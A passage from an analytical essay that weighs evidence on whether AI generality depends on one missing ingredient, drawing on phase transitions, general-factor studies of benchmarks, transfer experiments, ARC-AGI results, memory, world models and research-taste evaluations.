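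That makes a secret sauce look unlikely to appear late in a single training run. Suppose half of all examples need one skill and one in 1,000 needs another. The network would take equally long to learn both only if the widely needed skill were 500 times as difficult. A skill useful almost everywhere should therefore arrive early, as induction heads do, unless it is extraordinarily hard to learn, which it could be if it depended on a long chain of other skills.

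### Has anyone observed a broad transition?

In a transition that supported the full "secret sauce" argument, scores in law, programming and planning would all begin to climb within the same short stretch of training, even under scoring that gave partial credit. Disabling one mechanism would undo all of these gains, and adding it to an earlier copy of the model would produce them. The model would also have to be quite capable before the transition, because the argument is about a last ingredient.

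No published experiment has found a single ingredient that makes a model suddenly general. Induction heads are the closest example, but they form when a model can do very little else. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. These all describe the same model's writing, so one change in style could shift them together. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes the larger claim that the relationship between different capabilities shifts at a certain model size, while the loss shows no abrupt change. Its evidence comes from only eight Pythia models, and Zhao's results show how misleading a few runs can be.

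A smooth loss curve is fairly good evidence against a broad transition of this kind. If a model has 1,000 equally important skills, gaining one produces only 0.1 per cent of the total improvement, which is too little to notice. Gaining a mechanism behind 300 of them would produce 30 per cent, which would be visible in the curve.

But loss is averaged over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. If only one token in 1,000 requires careful reasoning, a model could become much better at reasoning with almost no change in its loss. These experiments also did not cover post-training, when models gain much of their reasoning ability and a broad transition could more easily go unnoticed.

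Training can't give a model an ability that its design rules out. Olsson's one-layer models never developed induction heads until the team changed how their attention worked, and Zhao's one-layer models failed at longer sums however wide they were. Researchers who knew only one-layer transformers could not have overcome these limits by making them wider. The change that produced induction heads added only one adjustable number per head, so a small idea can supply an ability that more size does not. But adding a second layer also produced induction heads, and developers were already using deeper networks.

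## Evidence from how skills vary together across tasks

If one ingredient drives performance everywhere, models that are good at mathematics should also tend to be good at law, programming and summarising the news. They are, and the pattern is usually more consistent in models than in people. Yudkowsky cited the correlation between people's mental abilities as one reason to expect big undiscovered insights, and Hanson replied that a shared resource could explain it. AI researchers can test such explanations more directly than psychologists can, because they can train a model on one skill and measure how its other skills change.

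### Components and factors

Suppose five models take three tests and get these scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Here mathematics and coding have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.9 with law.

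A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores. The first component uses whichever weights capture the most variation between models. In this example the weights are nearly equal, so the first component is close to a model's average score and accounts for about 91 per cent of the variation. The second component is the difference between a model's mathematics and coding scores and accounts for about 7 per cent. If the three tests were unrelated, each component would account for about a third.

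When every test counts positively towards one dominant dimension, psychologists call that dimension a general factor. Some studies find it with principal components and others with factor analysis, which is designed to explain only the variation that tests share. The percentages of variation explained are therefore only roughly comparable between the two methods.

### How strong is the general factor in AI?

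The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in human scores. Most studies of AI models find a higher share.

The main exception is one of the earliest studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which compared 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained the scores better than one: comprehension (33 per cent of the variation), predicting text (31 per cent) and reasoning (17 per cent). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, which is hard to explain if there is only one ability. But 29 models are very few for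 this kind of analysis, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly.

Larger samples have pointed towards one factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. As Krakauer notes, they described it as achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like accumulated knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) reported a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

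Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the 96 entries on a July 2026 leaderboard that had scores for all 12 tests. Each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate entry. The first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in scores. Four of the tests imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools, and Zhu wanted to know whether they measured anything beyond general ability.

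Two ways of checking gave different answers. A statistical rule that Zhu had chosen in advance found only one factor, so the work tests did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each work test in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 tests. A single average explained about 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained about 81 per cent. The three factors also predicted the eight academic tests better. (The advantage reversed under prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the work tests less well.)

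These answers are compatible. Under the rule, a second factor counts only if it is larger than random data would produce in a sample of 96, but a smaller factor can still bring a real, if small, gain in prediction. A single number leaves out a little about these models.

### What fell in "The Rise and Fall of G"

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is in how much of the variation between models a single dimension explains. He compared models released at about the same time, using five tests. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77 per cent among seven from April to September 2024. AI was still improving. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies stopped following the same recipe and began to specialise, for example in code or in long chains of reasoning.

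That is plausible, but one or two unusual models could explain much of a difference between two groups of seven models. A steeper fall, to 64 per cent on four tests after reasoning models arrived, is based on only four models. Krakauer could not confirm a second factor in any sample large enough to check. Some of the tests were also becoming too easy, which shrinks the real differences between models' scores, so random differences make up more of the variation.

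Krakauer also reports that once he subtracts the general component, models that do better on one test tend to do worse on others. Most of this pattern is arithmetic, though he reads it as a trade-off between skills. The component is close to a plain average, and if you subtract a model's average from its five scores, the remainders must add up to zero. If the remainders vary equally across models, their average correlation must be −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's figure of −0.24.

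### Putting every model on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats the general factor as something to measure, and gives each model a single number. The main difficulty is that old and new models rarely take the same tests, since tests that challenged GPT-3 are trivial for current models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which links the tests with this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

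Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply scores rise with capability. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the test's difficulty should score about 88 per cent, and a model one unit below about 12 per cent.

A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the expected scores closest to the real ones. The original version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks, either directly or through a chain of other benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be placed on the scale.

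The method assumes one dimension, so the evidence for a general factor is how well that assumption fits, not the existence of the index. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained about 81 per cent of the variation on average. Its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one.

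Even so, AI models' rankings on unrelated subjects are surprisingly similar. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between model rankings on two benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 for two from the same category.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for differences between models that a single capability score leaves out. The first component accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. The second was barely distinguishable from chance, but it separated models that were relatively good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from those relatively good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not also made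 its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

### Other ways to get a general factor

Burnham contrasts two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability has to be improved separately, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

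Model size can also produce a general factor. Larger models trained on more text are usually better at everything, so a sample that includes both small and large models will show strong correlations between tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation across 19 tasks. Adjusting each task for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

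Kearns concludes that the largest factor is mostly a stand-in for size, but his results suggest that the choice of equation matters at least as much. When he assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, that factor's share fell from 72 to 41 per cent, whether or not he included size.

Release date has a similar effect, because later models benefit from better data and methods as well as more computing power. In Zhu's sample, release date explained about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the uncertainty range included no reduction. When Krakauer removed the time trend from the 19 models with complete scores, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

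So a substantial general factor remains after either adjustment. It might reflect a common ability, or resources that neither a date nor a parameter count captures well, such as clean data and skilled engineers.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised a deeper objection to Spearman in 1916. He showed that a general factor can appear even if there is no general ability, because different tests draw on many of the same small abilities. Suppose there are 100 independent abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 75 of them. Any two tests will have about 56 abilities in common, which gives a correlation of about 0.75. With 12 such tests, the first component would account for about 77 per cent of the variation, close to the 79.4 per cent that Zhu found. Yet a developer who greatly improved one of the 100 abilities would hardly change any test score.

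Thomson's model is compatible with the first premise of the secret sauce argument, that different tasks draw on common abilities. But it undermines the inference from that premise to the claim that those abilities rest on one idea or a few. A supporter of the argument can reply that a single learning method might build all 100 abilities, much as language models learned both grammar and geography by predicting text.

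Some critics would drop the idea of a common ability. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly, by how well a model performs across many tasks, instead of treating intelligence as a hidden property that explains the performance. They point out that models' rankings on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often presented as a test of intelligence, differ a good deal from the rankings people give when they compare answers. Their proposal is a sensible way to measure generality, but it doesn't settle whether a common ability explains why a model does well across many tasks.

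These correlations also describe only differences between existing models, which limits what they can reveal about a missing ingredient. Everyone who takes an IQ test has had enough oxygen, so oxygen explains none of the differences in their scores, although nobody could take the test without it. The same goes for the transformer, which nearly all the models in these studies use. And if every model lacks the secret sauce, the correlations can't show what would happen if one of them got it.

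The general factor is harder to reconcile with the view that generality is all or nothing. Krakauer scores models along the first component, from 0 for the lowest in his sample to 100 for the highest. Llama 2 scores 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo 14, GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100. So models were already improving gradually across these tests as a whole. A threshold could still lie above all of these models, but anyone who believes this needs a reason to think that this kind of gradual improvement stops short of it.

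The choice of benchmarks may also make AI look more uniform than it is. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a general factor can only summarise the tests that people choose to include.

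### Does training on mathematics improve anything else?

Transfer experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect. Researchers train a model further on one subject and test it on others. If a single ingredient underlies general ability, training the model on mathematics should improve nearly all its other skills.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 public models that did well at mathematics and found that most had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over more reliably than models trained to imitate written solutions. The team then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, rewarding one copy for each correct answer and training another to imitate a stronger model's solutions.

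| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other tasks (conversation, following instructions, common sense) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved scores in all three groups, which is consistent with a common ability. But over half of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the average gain in other reasoning is about 10 points instead of 21. The initial planning score may have been so low partly because the untrained model did not answer in the expected form.

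The model trained by imitation did nearly as well at mathematics as the model trained with reinforcement learning, but its score on the third group of tasks fell by more than half, so its gain in mathematics was not a general improvement in thinking. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why it lost so much of its other skill.

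Gains from reinforcement learning do not always transfer either. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning on mathematics. After the first 100 steps, accuracy had risen by 1.7 percentage points on tasks from the same field and fallen by 0.3 points on tasks from other fields. The gap widened as training continued.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects, and measured each copy's gain in percentage points on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

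| Trained on | Gain in mathematics | Gain in science | Gain in logic | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Science | 21 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Logic | 24 | 13 | 77 | 3 |
| Puzzles | 18 | 19 | 13 | 27 |

The model got better at mathematics whatever it practised, but its gains in logic and puzzles were much larger when it practised those directly. Stories about liars can hardly have taught it algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had already seen a great deal of mathematics in its original training, and that almost any reasoning practice helped it use what it knew. It had probably seen far fewer puzzles, so it had less knowledge of them to draw on.

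That explanation fits an overhang, but it also implies that such practice helps little where the knowledge is missing. Practice in one subject could even hurt performance in another. One model's science score fell from 38 to 25 per cent after further training on mathematics.

Some of the improvement in mathematics may also have come from the way Yang and colleagues ran the test. Their models began at around 40 per cent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same starting model on the same problems and measured 71.6 per cent. Its own training on mathematics raised the score to 79.8 per cent, a gain of 8 points, compared with 26 for Yang and colleagues.

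In Yin and colleagues' experiments, training a model only on mathematics raised its score on a coding test from 58.5 to 82.9 per cent, though the training problems contained almost no code. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4 per cent.

The team also trained a copy on ordinary chat requests, using a second model to rate each answer for quality. Although it was trained without reference answers, this copy reached 79.2 per cent in mathematics and 82.3 per cent in coding, almost the same as the copy trained on mathematics. The two copies differed more in conversation. When a judge compared each model's replies with another model's, the starting model won 4 per cent of the time, the copy trained on mathematics won 30 per cent and the copy trained on chat won 61 per cent.

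Mathematics is therefore unlikely to have a special power to make models general. Quite different kinds of practice brought out much the same skill in mathematics and code, while good conversation depended far more on practising conversation. Most of the models these teams trained came from one family, Qwen, and the largest had 14 billion parameters, so larger models could transfer more. The experiments also changed only what a model practised, and a new design might benefit a wider range of skills.

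Burnham notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training material for particular industries. This is further evidence that practice in a few subjects doesn't improve all the others equally, though companies might still buy the material to gain a few extra points where customers pay most.

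## Evidence from abilities that AI has been said to lack

Training a model on more mathematics can only show the effect of that extra practice. If AI lacks something that ordinary practice doesn't supply, researchers need some idea of what it is before they can look for it, and several have proposed candidates. If one of these proposals is right, models should stay bad at the missing ability however large they become. Once someone supplies it, many unrelated skills should improve at about the same time.

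### Puzzles with a new rule each time

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. He designed a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, each with its own rule, so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The solver sees three to five pairs of small coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after some change. For example, the first grid of every pair might have blocks scattered at different heights, and the second might have the same blocks piled along the bottom. The solver then gets a new grid of scattered blocks and has to draw the result. It has two attempts, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong.

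On the ARC-AGI test, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet offers an explanation in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. He thinks earlier language models had stored millions of small procedures and could fetch one that suited a problem, but could not combine several into a new one. o3 could, apparently by searching through many possible chains of reasoning.

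This is close to what the secret sauce argument predicts. The knowledge was already there, one operation was missing, and scores rose sharply when OpenAI supplied it. But the rise was less abrupt than those figures make it look. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored roughly 20 per cent three months earlier, and programs built specially for the puzzles had passed 50 per cent that year. Scoring 87.5 per cent also cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. Christiano had expected new abilities to arrive first in a clumsy, expensive form. About a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 per cent at about $12 a puzzle.

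Some other skills did rise with o3's score. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored about 25 per cent, while earlier models had scored 2 per cent or less. It was also much better at programming. Reasoning models in general gained most in these same subjects, where answers can be checked. Even with the larger computing budget, o3 failed about 9 per cent of the public ARC-AGI puzzles, including some that people find easy. The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and it scored only about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

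A system can also do well on these puzzles without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76 per cent of a public set, almost the same as o3 scored on a private set in its cheaper setting.

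Vahdati and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, and scores have since risen a long way:

| Version | Format | Score in the survey | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grid puzzles with more steps | 54.2% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | 13% | 81.2%, or 100% with better memory |

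The first two scores in the last column come from ARC Prize's leaderboard, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores for the third version. The survey's 13 per cent came from a 2025 preview of six games, so it is not comparable with the later figures.

Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of program lost half to two-thirds of its score between the first version and the second. They inferred a fundamental weakness in combining rules. The length of the puzzles might be a simpler explanation. A solver that gets 90 per cent of steps right will finish 81 per cent of two-step puzzles but only 43 per cent of eight-step ones. If it gets 99 per cent of steps right, those figures become 98 and 92 per cent, and the large gap between the versions nearly disappears, as roughly happened during 2026.

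### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a simple turn-based game without stating the rules or the goal. The player has to find out what each button does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games at the March 2026 launch, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

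ARC Prize later analysed 160 recorded attempts by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find out why they too scored below 1 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move in one game that one button turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the container before pouring. Both models also repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on the wrong rules.

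Scores then climbed quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent about two weeks later. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra under the standard rules.

The scoring makes the rise look steeper. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good first-time human player needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that takes five times as many moves as the human gets 4 per cent, one that takes twice as many gets 25 per cent, and one that takes the same number gets 100 per cent. Better planning therefore raises the score faster than it reduces the number of moves. The scoring explains only part of the early models' low scores, though, since they could not finish most levels.

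The order in which the skills arrived is harder to reconcile with the "secret sauce" argument. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, when it scored 7.8 per cent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, was struck that a model able to post-train another model by itself could lose games that most people would win. If learning unfamiliar games were the last ingredient of general intelligence, models should have acquired that ability before they could do research mathematics.

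Broader measures also did not jump when models learned to play these games. GPT-6 was better than its predecessors at many things, as new models usually are. But METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would have grown perhaps two and a half times while the score on these games rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent.

### Memory and continual learning

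*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, sets out to measure AI against a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and scores each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
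| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zero for storing memories is the most striking score. Hendrycks and colleagues called this perhaps the most significant bottleneck and compared intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. The total score can't be used to test that comparison, because it is the sum of ten scores and one weakness can lower it by at most 10 points. Practical experience is a better test. GPT-5 was far more useful than GPT-4 although neither could form lasting memories, so improvements in other abilities helped a great deal without that ability.

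During 2026, developers found ways to give models something like a memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two of them. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move instead of discarding it. The other, called compaction, condenses a long record so that the model can keep working. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level under the standard rules, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

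The difference remained large for newer models. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning. According to Faisal, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8 to 97.5 per cent.

This looks a lot like a missing gear, but so far only on one test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were open to all of the company's programming customers and nobody had developed them for these games. Since customers could already use the settings, AI as a whole did not become more capable when OpenAI switched them on for a set of puzzles.

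Keeping a record is also different from continual learning. A person who couldn't form new memories might still finish a long task by using a good notebook, but would never get better at the job. Neither of OpenAI's settings changes the model's parameters, so the model is the same after a game as before it.

Agents improve within a task. On 134 long tasks in areas such as science and software, their average performance rose along a smooth S-shaped curve the longer they worked, and their speed of learning roughly doubled every three months across model generations. A stricter test would be to have a system do a job for several weeks, then take away its notes and measure how much of the improvement remained. Continual learning that passes this test is still a candidate for the missing ingredient, though partial versions arrived early and have been useful, as Christiano would expect.

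### Learning from fewer examples

Sutskever named a different weakness in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people, meaning they carry over much less of what they learn to new situations. He compared models to a hypothetical student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. A second student practises for only 100 hours and does nearly as well, and Sutskever expects that student to have the better career.

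Sutskever accepted that evolution trained people in advance for sight and movement, but not for mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. Since people learn those well too, he inferred that the brain has some better general way of learning, and he took people as proof that such a method is possible.

A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while developers commonly train a large language model on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. But once trained, a model may need very few examples to learn something new. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Neither the model nor the testers had instructions for the games, so this is a fairly direct comparison of how quickly each learned.

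The games are small and well defined, while Sutskever was also talking about judgement on the job, where feedback is slow and there is no score. The ARC results count less against his candidate than against Chollet's first one. A much better way of learning should also help with almost every subject, as the "secret sauce" argument requires.

AI has come far without learning as well as a child does. Developers have made up for its poor learning with huge amounts of text, practice and computing, and it can now do advanced mathematics. A method that learned as well as a child could still be extremely valuable, especially in fields with little data. But it would improve systems that were already very capable, so the leap would be smaller than the "secret sauce" argument suggests.

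### World models

LeCun's candidate for the missing ingredient is a world model, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. He argues that text contains too little about the physical world to teach a system such a model, and that predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details. In the designs he favours, a system watches video, learns to predict a simplified description of what comes next, and plans by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

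There is some evidence that this works. In 2025, LeCun's team at Meta trained a system called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could then control robot arms in laboratories it had never seen, and it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65 to 80 per cent of the time. That is impressive for so little training on robot data, but it is far from general competence.

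The results on ARC-AGI-3 support one half of LeCun's case and undermine the other. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made existing models work like physicists. Each model had to write the rules of a game as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what had happened so far, and plan its moves inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 per cent without any change to its parameters. (The team gave the model a second try with more reasoning on any game where it scored below 80, and kept the better result, which flatters the higher figure a little.)

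A usable world model made an enormous difference, as LeCun would expect, but a language model built it using abilities it already had. By September, GPT-6 Astra was turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules without that team's procedure. LeCun can fairly reply that a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours is very different from a kitchen, where a robot must handle things that bend, spill and slip. World models could therefore still be the missing ingredient for physical work, but they are a much weaker candidate for what AI lacks in general.

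Outside help of this kind can also fail to carry over to other tasks. Before the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 used a procedure built by hand for one known game and scored 97.1 per cent on that game but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Anyone who reports fixing a weakness should show that the fix works on tasks its designers had not seen.

### Choosing the right experiment

Research judgement, often called taste, is the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the results. It matters more than most candidates for the missing ingredient, because an AI with it could direct the search for whatever else was missing.

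*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgement from the rest of research. A model acting as the researcher decides which experiments to run and what their results mean. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes and runs the experiment code and sends back a report. The researcher has 40 hours on one powerful chip and up to 120 hours in total to reach the best score it can on an AI research task. If one researcher does better than another, the reason should be its choice of experiments, not its skill at programming.

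Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for comparison on eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as the best expert attempt on each task. Roughly speaking, it could match in about 17 hours of chip time a result that took the best expert 40 hours.

The trend is more informative than the record. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate of about 16-fold a year. If that pace was steady, models were about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts in December 2025 and matched them around June 2026. Models therefore seem to have had research judgement in a weak form that improved quickly, with no obvious moment when it appeared. Nothing dramatic seems to have happened when it passed the human level. Someone who believes in the secret sauce would instead expect an ability this important to be nearly useless until the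 missing ingredient arrived.

The tasks in *TasteVal* come with a goal and a score, so they leave out parts of research judgement that other studies cover. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers would agree with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, the model's true rate could be from about 50 to 70 per cent, but the model probably did worse than the researchers.

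In *rTaste* (2026), models had to propose five cheap first experiments. About three in five proposals from four larger models met the standard, compared with about one in five from two smaller models. This gap suggests that this kind of judgement improves with general ability. *rTaste* also cites a METR assessment of four leading companies, which found no sign that any of them let agents choose the direction of research or decide how to spend the budget.

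Giving AI better judgement has so far brought a useful but modest gain, about what one would expect from a good tool. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave a research agent a second system that predicted which of its ideas were most promising. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to as much as 0.729, and it took about 15 hours to match the result it had previously reached in 24.

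### One weakness or many?

People often call AI's abilities jagged, because a model can be superb at one task and poor at another that seems no harder. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, gives figures for the company's own research. In October, its agents completed about 46 per cent of the tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models.

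A single weakness could produce both numbers, so the gap between them doesn't prove that the tasks need different abilities, only one of which agents have. Suppose agents have one unreliable skill, such as noticing their own mistakes, that works 79 per cent of the time. If monitoring a training run requires that skill once, agents succeed 79 per cent of the time. If writing the serving code requires it six times, they succeed about 24 per cent of the time, because 0.79 to the sixth power is about 0.24.

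If the tasks depend on one skill, and researchers raised that skill to 90 per cent, success at monitoring would rise to 90 per cent and success at writing serving code to 53 per cent. If the tasks depend on separate skills, either could improve while the other stayed where it was. A single month's figures can't settle which explanation is right, so the useful evidence is how scores for different kinds of task change over time.

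Other test results point to several weaknesses. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models and people a game in which they had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. The people made mistakes mostly because they forgot earlier moves. The models had a complete record of their moves but still made mistakes, mainly when shown the boxes as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.631 from pictures alone and 0.989 with a verbal description that added no information, so it needed to make better use of what it saw.

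AI's effect on discovery has also been uneven. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records for making computer methods more efficient, such as the time needed to train a small language model. AI had contributed to two of them. By August, none had clearly sped up as mathematics and the search for security flaws had. Records could be slow to change because the easy gains are gone, so this is only moderate evidence. But if AI had recently gained one ability that all discovery depends on, we would expect a larger effect across these fields.

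### The moving target

Doubters complain that believers name a new ingredient whenever AI acquires the old one. For example, LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that o3 had fixed the basic limitation of language models, but a year later ARC Prize (2025) still thought that AGI needed new ideas. The foundation plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

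The complaint is partly unfair to Chollet. He wrote in the same analysis that o3 was not AGI, and that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard hasn't changed, but such tasks have become much harder to find. It took five years for an AI to score above 85 per cent on the first version of his test, less than a year and a half on the second, and less than six months on the third if models are allowed to keep their reasoning.

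People also name different ingredients, so when one candidate fails, another can still be right. But each failure should lower the probability that there is a secret sauce at all. Suppose someone gives each of five candidates a 10 per cent chance of being the secret sauce, and gives a 50 per cent chance to there being none. If AI acquires three of the five and no leap follows, the other two hold 20 of the remaining 70 percentage points, so the probability of a secret sauce falls from 50 to about 29 per cent. Someone who then adds three new candidates and returns to 50 per cent is ignoring the evidence from the three that failed.

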